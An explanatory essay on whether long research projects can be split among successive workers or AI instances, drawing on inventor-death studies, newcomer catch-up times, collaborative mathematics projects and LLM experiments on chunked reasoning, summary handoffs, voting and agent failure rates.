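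Researchers who traced the histories of software bugs found that even a simple bug's history depended heavily on social, organisational and technical knowledge that nobody could recover from the electronic records alone. The records gave an incomplete and often wrong account of how people had worked together. *Research*, a textbook chapter on studies of programming, reports that the digital record of every bug they traced was missing some key insight or action. The chapter also cites a later examination of thousands of bug reports, which found that many were misdescribed.

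Wrong entries could do more damage than gaps, because a newcomer has no reason to question them.

But little of this is evidence that the missing knowledge is hard to write down. People who have just solved a problem together can usually say who had the idea and why they chose that solution, but like Newman with his nudges, they have little reason to record it. Reconstructing how a team fixed a bug also takes much more information than continuing from the repaired code, so a successor may not have needed some of the missing history.

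AI agents are in a better position here because they act mainly by writing text and commands, all of which software can save. In Liu's game worlds, a newcomer with the complete record did as well as an agent that had played every game itself. In a three-year project, the difficulty would be finding the important parts of such a record.

### When a co-inventor dies

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, examined what happens when a team loses a member but all its written records survive. They used patent and tax records for more than 750,000 American inventors from 1996 to 2012.

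They couldn't simply compare people who had lost a co-inventor with everyone else. Inventors with many partners are more likely to lose one, and they also tend to earn more and patent more. So for each of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, they found a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents by the year of the death. They then followed the co-inventors of both, 14,150 people who had lost a partner and 13,350 whose matched partner had lived. The effect of a death is

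(after − before, for those who lost a partner) − (after − before, for the comparison group)

The subtraction matters because earnings and patents change with age, and because everyone in the sample had patented something before the date of the real or imagined death. This selection alone can make their later years look less productive. Before the deaths, earnings and patents followed similar paths in the two groups, which suggests that the comparison is fair.

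The two groups then slowly diverged. After eight years, people who had lost a partner were earning about $7,000 a year (4%) less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower.

Missing paperwork probably did not cause this loss. If a death had disrupted the laboratory or left its records in confusion, other inventors at the same firm should have suffered too, but at firms with fewer than 2,000 employees they patented slightly more. The loss was concentrated among the dead inventor's close collaborators. It grew steadily with the time since a pair's first joint patent, and every four additional years added about as much as the average loss.

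Survivors whose firms had many similar inventors nearby found new co-inventors sooner, but they lost just as much in earnings and patents as other survivors. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that the pairs had built up *team-specific capital* over the years, something valuable that a survivor can't quickly rebuild with someone else.

This is some of the best evidence that an important part of research exists only between people, though it isn't clear that the missing part is knowledge of a project. Averaged over the years after a death, survivors applied for about 9% fewer patents. Excluding patents shared with the dead inventor (or with the matched living inventor), the drop is only about 3%. Most of the loss therefore consists of joint inventions that never happened. A death also removes the partner's labor, whereas in a handoff someone else would take the partner's place and read their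 notes.

Most of the pairs weren't in the middle of a project, either. The typical pair had one joint patent, which they had applied for about six years before the death. The survivor mainly lost the chance to work well with the same person again. Jaravel and colleagues think working well together depends partly on trust and on the effort people make when they expect a partnership to last. Both matter in human teams, but neither is a fact about the research that a successor would need to know.

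If output falls by 15%, producing the same amount takes about 18% more labour, which is well within any of the caps on labour discussed so far. The survivors kept their own knowledge, though, so replacing a whole team at once would presumably reduce output more.

In a German study, *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) examined 845 unexpected deaths of inventors and also found a lasting, though moderate, fall in their co-inventors' output. But there was no such fall among co-inventors who had the same employer as the person who died. These co-inventors were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

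Poege and colleagues think the firm needed the surviving collaborators to fill the gap and so gave them more resources, which made up for the loss of their partner. The collaborators may instead have been able to carry on because they still had the files, the equipment and the other people on the project. Either way, the people most likely to have shared unfinished work with the dead inventor showed no lasting loss of output.

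Grief might also make survivors less productive. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, avoid that problem by studying American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on their teams later produced fewer and less influential patents, while those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. This supports the idea that teams have value of their own. But inventors lose more than their colleagues in a bankruptcy, and those who choose to move together probably already worked well together.

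### How long newcomers take to catch up

Someone who joins a project has its written records but no experience of working on it, so a newcomer's speed is the most direct measure of how long it takes to pick up the work from those records. For example, METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same software issues.

The contractors fixed the issues, so they must have got everything they needed from the code, the problem description, and their own tests. They spent the extra time rebuilding context, so it isn't evidence about knowledge that no record could contain. The comparison is also rough, because it covered only a few issues and the two groups may have differed in skill as well as familiarity with the code. A better test would time the same people before and after they got to know the code.

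The gap should shrink as tasks get longer, since a newcomer has to learn the code only once. One participant in an online discussion of the result guessed that on a month-long task, someone who already knew the project would be only two to four times as fast as a newcomer, and on some tasks hardly any faster.

In Kwa and colleagues' study, the time horizon of AI models seemed to double about every 70 days on a well-known set of issues from public software projects, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. One possible reason is that the difficulty ratings for the public issues are time estimates for someone who already knows the code. They may underestimate an outsider's time most on the easiest issues, which would make AI progress look faster than it was. This fits the argument above, but METR didn't compare contractors with maintainers on month-long tasks,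 so the figure of two to four times remains a guess.

It is a more pessimistic guess than it sounds. If a newcomer takes k times as long as a maintainer over a task of t hours, and works at the same speed after catching up, the reload time is

r = (k − 1) · t

On a one-hour task, ratios of 5 and 18 imply reload times of 4 and 17 hours. If reload time were the same on longer tasks, it would add only 2% to 10% to a month's work (167 hours). For a newcomer to take two to four times as long on that month's work, the reload time would have to be between 167 and 500 hours. The guess is therefore right only if longer tasks require much more knowledge of the project, or if newcomers stay slower for a long time.

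The first assumption is plausible because a repair may involve one file, while a month's work may depend on many parts of the system and the reasons behind their design. By the earlier formula, a chain of workers with those reload times could finish a project with twice the labour of a continuous thinker if each worker stayed for 334 to 1,000 hours, or two to six months. Those stays are far longer than a working week but much shorter than the chemist's three years.

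These figures are for people. An AI would read the code and notes much faster, but if catching up also means watching battery cells fail, it would have to wait as long as the chemist did.

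## Case studies from mathematics

The chemist's replacements might have to watch cells fail before they understood her notes. Mathematicians have no apparatus to get used to, and a finished proof should contain every step, so a competent stranger should be able to check it and build on it without meeting its author. Mathematics is therefore the hardest test for the claim that written records are not enough. If even mathematicians depend on each other's unwritten understanding, scientists in less exact fields are unlikely to manage without it.

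### Proving one lemma without the rest

In December 2020 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn publicly challenged others to check his and Dustin Clausen's proof of a theorem by writing all of it in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every logical step is valid. He had struggled with the proof for much of 2019, and Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that he wasn't entirely sure of it. Commelin (2022) announced in *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* that the volunteers he led had finished on 14 July 2022.

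The contributors worked from the Lean community's public *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, which sets out the proof in detail alongside the computer version. A blueprint consists of definitions and lemmas (small intermediate results), each with a precise statement, a sketch of its proof in ordinary mathematical language, and a link to its Lean code. Software draws them as nodes in a graph, with lines showing which results depend on which and colours showing how much work remains.

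Euclid's proof that the primes never run out makes a small example. Its blueprint could have three nodes:

- A: every whole number above 1 has a prime factor.
- B: no prime divides two consecutive whole numbers.
- C: for every n, there is a prime larger than n.

To prove C, take the number n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. By A, it has a prime factor p. If p were n or smaller, it would also divide n!, and B rules that out. So p is larger than n.

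Someone can prove A without knowing that anyone wants a larger prime. Someone else can prove C before anyone has proved A or B, because Lean lets people use an unproved lemma if they mark the gap with the word "sorry". Each person needs to understand only the statement they are proving and the statements of the lemmas it relies on, however long the proofs of those lemmas are. When Lean accepts the proof, everyone knows that this piece is finished.

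The clever step in Euclid's proof, though, is thinking of n! + 1, and whoever wrote the blueprint had already done that. A worker given only C would have to find that idea and then invent A and B.

In June 2021, after the volunteers had checked the part of the proof that worried him most, Scholze said that he had been unable to keep all of its objects in his head at once while looking for the proof. Commelin told him that, with Lean always displaying the current goal, he had formalised the argument while seeing only one or two steps ahead. Scholze also said that the project had taught him why his own proof worked. He was available to answer questions throughout, so the volunteers weren't strangers working only from a document. But the project is good evidence that people can work through a very difficult argument in small pieces, each requiring much less understanding than finding the argument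 did. AI agents now do similar work much faster. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean software, one such project of 10,445 lines of Lean took ten days in March 2026.

### Twenty-two million small problems

The Liquid Tensor volunteers had a proof to work from. In September 2024 Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, launched a project to test whether a crowd could work in a similar way on unanswered questions.

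The *Equational Theories Project* studied which laws imply which others, for operations that combine two things to get a third. For example, the commutative law says that the order doesn't matter, and the associative law says that the grouping doesn't matter. Averaging two numbers shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. The average is the same in either order, but averaging 0 with 0 and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked whether each one implies each of the others, which makes 22,028,942 questions.

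*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a contributor could choose a few of the project's questions and one technique without needing to understand anyone else's work. Software stopped two people from claiming the same task. A computer tried every multiplication table with up to four elements, and 524 of these tables were enough to settle about 62% of the questions. By 14 April 2025, more than fifty people had together answered all of the questions, and Lean had checked the proofs.

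By that count the project was almost perfectly divisible, but the tasks took very unequal amounts of time. On 16 October 2024, at most seven weeks after the launch, only 362 answers were still unknown. Settling those and finishing the formal proofs took another six months. About two dozen questions needed delicate constructions of their own, and the hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Early work still helped with that proof, which combined several techniques that contributors had developed on other problems, and more than one person wrote the code.

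Contributors wrote the blueprint as they went along, because nobody had a proof to base it on beforehand. The project also needed maintainers who understood the whole project, and Bolan and colleagues compare their role to that of the lead scientist on a large experiment. When too few people were keeping track of all of it, contributors built a theory of one kind of object before realising that Lean's standard library already had it. By then, switching wasn't worth the trouble. Naur's group B had made much the same mistake with its compiler.

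Tao's team also chose the problem because it would suit a large group of contributors. Bolan and colleagues point out that an ordinary mathematics project usually has a few extremely hard problems, and that partial progress on them is difficult to turn into clean partial results.

### A field that emptied

William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, thought that even finished mathematics is held mainly in people's heads. His paper *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) describes written documents as a support for knowledge that belongs to a community of people thinking about the same topic. He found this especially true of geometry, where it is hard to write a document that reflects how people think. He suspected that documents come much closer in some algebraic fields.

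He estimates in his essay that one specialist can often explain the proof of an important theorem to another in the same subfield in minutes. A talk to a group of specialists takes an hour, and the paper might be 15 or 20 pages long and take a specialist hours or days to read. In conversation, people can draw, gesture and ask about the part they don't follow, whereas a writer has to translate ideas into symbols and a reader has to translate them back.

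Thurston's first subject was foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was solving its open problems. Students stopped entering it, although plenty of good questions remained. By the time of the essay, he thought few people understood the subject as well as specialists had back then.

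William Thurston gives two reasons why mathematicians left foliation theory after his early results. First, his papers relied on background that he didn't explain and that newcomers had no standard way to learn, and they contained remarks that most readers found cryptic. Second, other mathematicians wanted theorems of their own to prove, and he seemed to be proving them all. Better writing could have fixed much of the first problem. The second arose from career concerns, which a chain of AI instances wouldn't have.

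He tried to do better with his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. Starting as an undergraduate, he had spent years building an intuition for it that almost nobody shared. He conjectured that all such spaces have a certain geometric structure, and two or three years later he proved this for a large class of them. At first he could hardly explain the proof, because "the infrastructure was in my head". At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, and for other parts the reverse was true. Some parts would have taken more than an hour with anyone there.

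So he concentrated on teaching people how to think about the subject. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring, but that their seminar had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. Eventually many mathematicians gained a working understanding of the subject, and some found other proofs of his theorem.

Thurston's work is a very clear case of one person slowly building an understanding that he could not simply hand over. Other people did acquire it without repeating his whole career, but he spent years explaining it, and his readers needed weeks for each section.

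*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget its context. Thurston was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a grand insight without fully publishing the proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they complained that he had steered the discussion away from the goal of putting proofs in the written record. Thurston regretted not publishing more. He could probably have written down some of what his colleagues could learn only from him.

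### Ten thousand pages with few readers

Group theorists faced a related problem after they had apparently finished classifying the finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, a little like the primes in arithmetic. The classification theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in several hundred papers totaling more than 10,000 pages.

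Much of this fits the idea that many people can carry out one plan. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for completing the classification, and different people worked on different steps. He announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, and for years most mathematicians believed that the written record was complete too. However, one part of the proof relied on an unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a new proof of that part in 2004, which took more than 1,200 pages.

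With the theorem apparently proved, few young people entered the field. The aging experts worried that after their deaths nobody would know how the papers fitted together or how to repair the mistakes in them. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun in the early 1980s to write a *second-generation proof*, a shorter version of the argument in one place. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. The tenth came out in 2023, when Lyons and Solomon were in their seventies.

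Thurston's figures give a rough reload time. A specialist reading 20 pages a day would need 500 working days, or about two years, to get through 10,000 pages. The new version would still take a year if it comes to about half that length. Only people who already understood the material could condense it, as the alchemist in Alexander's story warned, and they have spent about forty years on it.

But few people need to read the whole proof. Mathematicians who use the classification need only its statement, and someone repairing one step needs only that step and the statements it connects to. Computer checking can also preserve certainty that a proof is correct after the experts who understood it have died. In 2012 Georges Gonthier's team finished a computer-checked version of one early component, whose original proof was about 255 pages long, after six years of work. The experts' knowledge of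 why the whole argument is structured as it is would be easier to lose, and anyone who wanted to shorten or extend the proof would miss that knowledge most.

### Looking for a plan in public

Mathematicians seem to divide the work well once somebody has a plan, but in most of these cases a few people took a long time to find the plan. Scholze struggled for much of a year, and Thurston built up his intuition over many years. Andrew Wiles worked almost alone for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is Ngo's example of a project that people could break into subtasks. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research group Epoch AI that he may find a solution in the middle of the night, but typically only after he has "marinated" in the problem for months. He wasn't sure whether those months contribute something mystical or just let him compress a lot of ideas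 into a manageable package. A person could perhaps pass such a package on to someone else.

The first Polymath project tested whether people could share this part of the work. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem that doesn't naturally split into subtasks. He chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which concerns a game like noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If you fill any fixed share of the squares, say 1%, some of them must form a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 using advanced tools from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof of an important special case.

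His rules encouraged people to think in public. A comment could be tentative or even wrong, and the ideal one was a "quantum of progress", according to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013). Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, quotes a guideline against writing anything that required going away to calculate on paper, though participants didn't follow it strictly. Less than six weeks after the start, Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. They had found a proof of the full theorem, though not by the approach he had suggested. The group published it that October as *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), under the collective pseudonym Polymath.

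So one person does not have to do the whole search for a plan, though in this project the search did not spread very widely. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people with notable contributions after seven weeks. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reported that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Gowers had hoped that many people would each contribute a little, but he concluded that even a small contribution required an understanding of the big picture.

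Michael Nielsen, who set up the project's wiki, suggested why. Someone joining an open-source software project has to understand the current code, often only part of it, but doesn't have to read all the discussions that led to it. Polymath was hard to follow without reading much of the discussion, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) put at 800 substantive comments and 170,000 words. Reading that many words takes about 12 hours at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and following the mathematics would take several times as long. Participants wrote frequent summaries, which must have helped, but the argument was still scattered across hundreds of comments when they came to write the paper.

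A newcomer would also have had trouble telling which comments mattered. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights in Polymath projects. The students did only about as well as software that relied on features such as a comment's wording. The paper also compared these projects with similar ones on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and found that fewer people wrote most of the comments when the problem was real research.

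Polymath therefore partly supports each side. The main participants stayed from start to finish, so the project had several continuous thinkers, and nobody tried replacing them halfway through. But they exchanged ideas almost entirely in writing, and that was enough to build a plan that none of them had at the start. Outsiders could also use the written record. Within weeks, Tim Austin had written another proof of the theorem and cited the project as crucial to his work. *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) later gave a much simpler argument modelled on Polymath's published proof.

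The stay was also short. A trained mathematician working full time for six weeks would have spent about 240 hours on the problem, less than the shortest stay (334 hours) in the estimates for newcomers to a software project. It is less clear whether 240 hours would be enough for a less promising problem, since Gowers's group knew that the theorem was true and started with a specific approach. Tao has said that famous conjectures may suit the format less well, because experts already know which approaches fail.

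A later project shows the limits of a crowd more clearly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes a public effort to understand and improve his argument. Participants could measure any progress by the size of the bound, which they cut to 4,680. James Maynard then reduced it to 600 with a new method, which Tao found independently, and a second round of the project used that method to reach 246.

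Even the search for a plan can pass from one person to another over a longer period. In the early 1980s Richard Hamilton began developing a method that he hoped would prove Thurston's conjecture about three-dimensional spaces, but he couldn't overcome some of the obstacles. Grigori Perelman studied Hamilton's papers and lectures, worked on the problem largely alone for about seven years, and completed the proof in 2002 and 2003. The proof did not need one continuous thinker, although both men worked on it for years.

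## Experiments that split a language model's work into short stretches

Researchers can run two identical copies of a language model on the same problem with the same budget, letting one keep everything it has written and making the other start afresh every few pages. A similar experiment on a person is impossible, because a mathematician can't do the same seven years of work twice, once with all her memories and once with only her notes.

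### Clearing the context every few pages

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers a hard question. Each new token (a word or part of one) depends on all the tokens before it, so a chain twice as long needs about four times as much of this part of the computation. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tried to avoid that cost with a procedure they call Delethink:

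1. The model reads the question and thinks for up to 8,000 tokens, or about 20 textbook pages.
2. If it hasn't finished, a program deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of the thinking (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000.
3. The model reads what is left as a new prompt and thinks for another 4,000 tokens, and the program clears the context again.
4. After five chunks, the model has thought for 24,000 tokens but has never had many more than 8,000 in view.

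The model doesn't write a separate handoff note, so anything a later chunk needs must be in the last 4,000 tokens before the cut. The model learns to put the needed information there through reinforcement learning. It makes eight attempts at each mathematics problem and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely, in every chunk. An attempt that restates a useful result just before a cut is more likely to succeed, so the model can learn to do this without instructions on what to keep.

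Aghajohari and colleagues trained one copy of a small model this way and another to reason in one unbroken chain, each with 24,000 tokens for reasoning. The chunked copy scored higher on three sets of competition problems, and the same or slightly higher on science questions and programming. A third copy, limited to 8,000 tokens with no continuation, did 5.5% worse than the chunked one, so the later chunks helped.

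At this length, chunking only cut the time for each training step from 249 seconds to 215. Below about 30,000 tokens, it needs slightly more arithmetic than training without chunks, because the model has to process the carried-over text again. The saving grows with length. For chains of around 95,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that training on a single Nvidia H100 chip would take 7 months with chunking and 27 months without.

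The researchers also let the trained copies think for longer than they had in training. The copy trained on unbroken chains stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, but the one trained on chunks was still improving at 128,000. Good handoffs explain only part of this difference, because clearing the context also helped the copy trained on unbroken chains, raising its score on one set of problems by nearly 4%. The researchers attribute this to the short context, which makes the model behave as if it still has room to continue, so it keeps working when it would otherwise have stopped.

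Chunks of 4,000 tokens worked almost as well as chunks of 8,000, but chunks of 2,000 were clearly worse. Without special training, models working in 2,000-token chunks almost never reached a final answer, however many chunks they had. Ought's programmers, who had ten minutes each, had similar trouble. Chunk length often mattered more than the amount carried over. With 8,000-token chunks, three related models did about equally well whether they carried over 7,000 tokens or 1,000 (two or three pages). A fourth model, built for much longer contexts, did better when it carried over more.

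A competition problem suits this method because the model usually has little to carry from one chunk to the next, perhaps a few equations and a list of the cases still to check. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore looked for a task on which the method would fail, and chose crosswords, where every word already found limits the words that cross it. Two larger models did about as well with chunks as without on 7-by-7 grids, but did worse with chunks on 14-by-14 grids.

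The researchers suggest that the grid and its entries can be too much to carry over. But a full 14-by-14 grid has only 196 squares, and its letters would easily fit in a few thousand tokens. These models had no training in the method, and the prompt included no warning that earlier text would disappear. Some of the loss may therefore come from the models not writing down information that would have fit, which training could probably reduce.

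### Training a model to hand over

Later systems carry over a summary instead of the last text the model wrote. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a design in which a model repeatedly summarises its reasoning and continues from the summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) applies a similar method to agents, which act on files and programs as well as think. The agent keeps its last few actions along with the summary, and it is trained both to write the summaries and to do the task.

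*CompactionRL* also kept the model doing the work the same and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, a test that would be hard to run with people. The working model's success rate depended on which model had written its summaries. Failures after a handoff can therefore come from the model that wrote the summary, even when the model reading it is capable of doing the task.

Training a model to write good summaries gets harder as the work gets longer. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a summary's effect depends on many later actions and often on further summaries. If the agent fails after five summaries, the final result doesn't show which of them, if any, left out something important. *RECAP* therefore adds a training signal that evaluates each summary directly.

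That may work when the value of a detail becomes clear within a few hundred actions, but the chemist's kink mattered 18 months after she saw it. A system could learn from the final result to record such a detail only if it trained on projects at least that long. Otherwise, it would have to learn the habit on shorter projects and apply it to research. These systems also base each new summary on the previous one, and that practice caused most of the loss in Liu's chains of game-playing agents.

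### A million steps without an error

In chunked reasoning, the model still decides how to solve the problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead supplied the strategy and split a million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves. For each move, a fresh instance of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions.

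When answers were short, about one in 1,000 was wrong. At that rate, a chain with no error correction would have an even chance of going wrong within about 700 moves. The researchers therefore asked several instances for every move and accepted an answer only when it was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

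1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the system has about a 99.9% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. The program also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a long answer often meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made no errors.

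Voting costs little only when the pieces are small. When each instance makes several moves, two instances agree only if they both get every move right or make the same mistake. By the researchers' cost formula, if 99% of single moves are right, having each instance do 100 moves roughly doubles the cost of the puzzle, but having it do 1,000 multiplies the cost by more than 10,000. Simon's watchmakers had the same problem when a piece took much longer to assemble than the usual time between interruptions.

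The experiment is strong evidence that length alone doesn't require one continuous worker. But it is little evidence about research, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They distinguish *execution*, following a plan, from *insight*, coming up with one, and they tested only execution. In an early attempt to go further, they had agents split large multiplications into simpler ones, voting on how to do so, with promising results. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such small steps, or can be divided only in ways that are too hard to find.

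Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. Suppose 30% of chemists shown the kinked voltage curves in the fourth month would have thought them worth following up, and the rest would have called them noise. By the formula above, voting with a margin of three would lead to a follow-up only about 7% of the time. Voting protects a project from slips, but it makes the project even less likely to pursue something most workers would dismiss.

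### When old mistakes stay in view

A model may also get worse because it can see its own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. A model that was right on 99% of turns would have a 50% chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake, but the best of these models fell below 50% within 15 turns.

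To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave a model a made-up record of earlier turns in which a chosen share of its answers was wrong, and measured how often it handled turn 100 correctly. Smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on the first turn even when the record had no errors, so a long context alone hurt their accuracy. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them.

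Very large models had almost no trouble with 100 turns of error-free history, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. Removing the earlier turns helped, and a handoff has the same effect because a worker who receives only a correct running total can't copy the previous worker's mistakes.

This reason for a fresh start may already be much weaker. With reasoning switched on, the models that Sinha and colleagues tested did equally well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. But the task had a simple state that the model could update one number at a time, whereas a model halfway through an investigation may have good reasons to look back at its earlier work.

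Clearing the context doesn't remove errors from the files, either. In Ought's relay, the faulty line of code passed from player to player because it was in the program they inherited. But a record of mistakes can be useful. Whoever replaces the chemist needs her list of failed explanations to avoid spending a month retesting one. The best handoff would keep the lessons of failed attempts and leave out the confused reasoning behind those attempts, though telling them apart takes some judgement.

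### The half-life of an agent

How much does an agent gain from stopping to check its work? A simple model by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford gives a way to calculate it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

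S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. This is the same as its 50% time horizon. One way to get such a curve is for a task to consist of many steps in a row, all of which the agent must get right.

If an agent has a half-life of 10 hours, its chance of success halves four times over a 40-hour task, to 6.25%, or one in 16. If nobody can tell whether an attempt has failed until it ends, getting one success takes 640 hours on average.

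If the task is split into four 10-hour pieces, someone could check each piece and have an agent redo it if it is wrong. Assuming the checks are reliable and take no time, each piece takes two attempts on average, or 20 hours, and the whole task takes 80 hours. Splitting it into eight five-hour pieces would bring the total down to about 57 hours.

Shorter pieces aren't always better when each new worker has to catch up. If every piece begins with an hour of reading, the work takes about 89 hours in ten-hour pieces and about 92 in two-hour pieces. The best length is a little over four hours, which brings the total down to about 70. Shorter pieces add useful checkpoints but also more reading time, and for this agent the best length is less than half its time horizon.

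The calculation depends heavily on the check. Suppose it passes one in ten of the failed ten-hour pieces. Then about 9% of the accepted pieces are faulty, and all four are sound only 68% of the time. The chemist's 6,000 hours would divide into 600 such pieces. For an even chance that every accepted piece is sound, the check could miss only about one failure in 865, unless later workers found and repaired the faults. A program that checks proofs could meet that standard, but a check on half-formed explanations of battery failure probably could not.

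### Does an agent become steadier as it goes on?

Ord offered the constant failure rate as a rough starting point, and there was already some evidence against it. At a constant rate, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third of its half-life, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was a quarter to a sixth. People departed even further from the pattern. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so at a constant rate they should have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

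Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. In terms of the half-life, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^a)

If a is 1, the failure rate is constant. If a is below 1, failures become rarer the longer the agent works, and if it is above 1, they become more common. The estimates of a were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong.

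If an agent has become less likely to fail over 30 hours of work, handing the task to a fresh copy loses that advantage. The table compares three values of a for the same 40-hour task and ten-hour half-life. It ignores reload time and assumes that an agent's failure rate starts over with each new piece.

| Failure rate during the task | One unbroken attempt succeeds | Four 10-hour pieces all succeed, no checks | Hours needed if only whole attempts are checked | Hours needed with four checked pieces |
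|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (a = 0.6) | 20% | 6.25% | 197 | 80 |
| Constant (a = 1) | 6.25% | 6.25% | 640 | 80 |
| Rising (a = 2) | 0.0015% | 6.25% | 2.6 million | 80 |

With reliable checks, dividing this task saves work whether agents become steadier as they go, stay equally steady, or become less steady. Without checks, dividing it does harm if they become steadier, makes no difference if they stay the same, and helps if they become less steady. So how agents' steadiness changes matters far more for a project whose intermediate results nobody can check.

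Hamilton's curve can't settle that, because each point on it averages many tasks, some of which are harder per hour than others. Suppose an agent's half-life is 2 hours on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the other half, and that its failure rate never changes within a task. It would complete about 45% of ten-hour tasks and 38% of 20-hour tasks. If its failure rate were instead the same on every task, an agent that completed 45% of ten-hour tasks would complete only 20% of 20-hour tasks. The first agent's failure rate would appear to drop as a task goes on, but only because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

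Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of this kind can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. But METR usually ran each model several times on the same task, and those repeated runs provide more information than the curve does. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent is exactly as likely to complete a ten-hour task in both of two runs as to complete a 20-hour task of the same kind in one. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent would succeed in both runs on 38% of ten-hour tasks, which matches its success rate on 20-hour ones. If agents became less likely to fail as they worked, they would complete a 20-hour task once more often than they would complete a ten-hour task twice.

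Zhao found no clear sign of this for any model in METR's public data. For the five strongest models in the first version of the data, the evidence instead suggested that the failure rate rises during a task. This result was weaker in the second version, where it held for three of the five strong models that had enough runs on separate occasions. It disappeared for all ten strong models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

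Even a clear result could mean either that agents become less reliable as they work or that longer tasks are harder for them in a way that the time humans need doesn't reflect. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping some partway through. For now, the data doesn't support the claim that agents benefit from time spent on a task the way people seem to.

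In 2026, Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote METR's original time-horizon paper, gave five possible reasons why models do worse on longer tasks. Two are close to what Ord and Sinha describe. One is that longer tasks give random errors more chances to occur. The other is that longer tasks take models further from the situations they trained on, including into contexts full of their own mistakes. Checks and fresh starts could help with both.

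Chan's other three reasons suggest different remedies. Long tasks are often less well defined and need more judgement, and some need specialised knowledge that is hard to look up. Splitting the work wouldn't supply the judgement or the knowledge, though a better model might. Long tasks also require a worker to manage time and resources, and to abandon an approach that isn't working. A coordinating program can set deadlines, but something still has to decide whether to abandon an approach after a month of unproductive experiments.

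Chan also explains that METR tries to avoid long tasks that are obviously a string of short ones. METR's time horizons may therefore underestimate what a chain of agents could do on projects that divide easily.

### Reproducing research from hints

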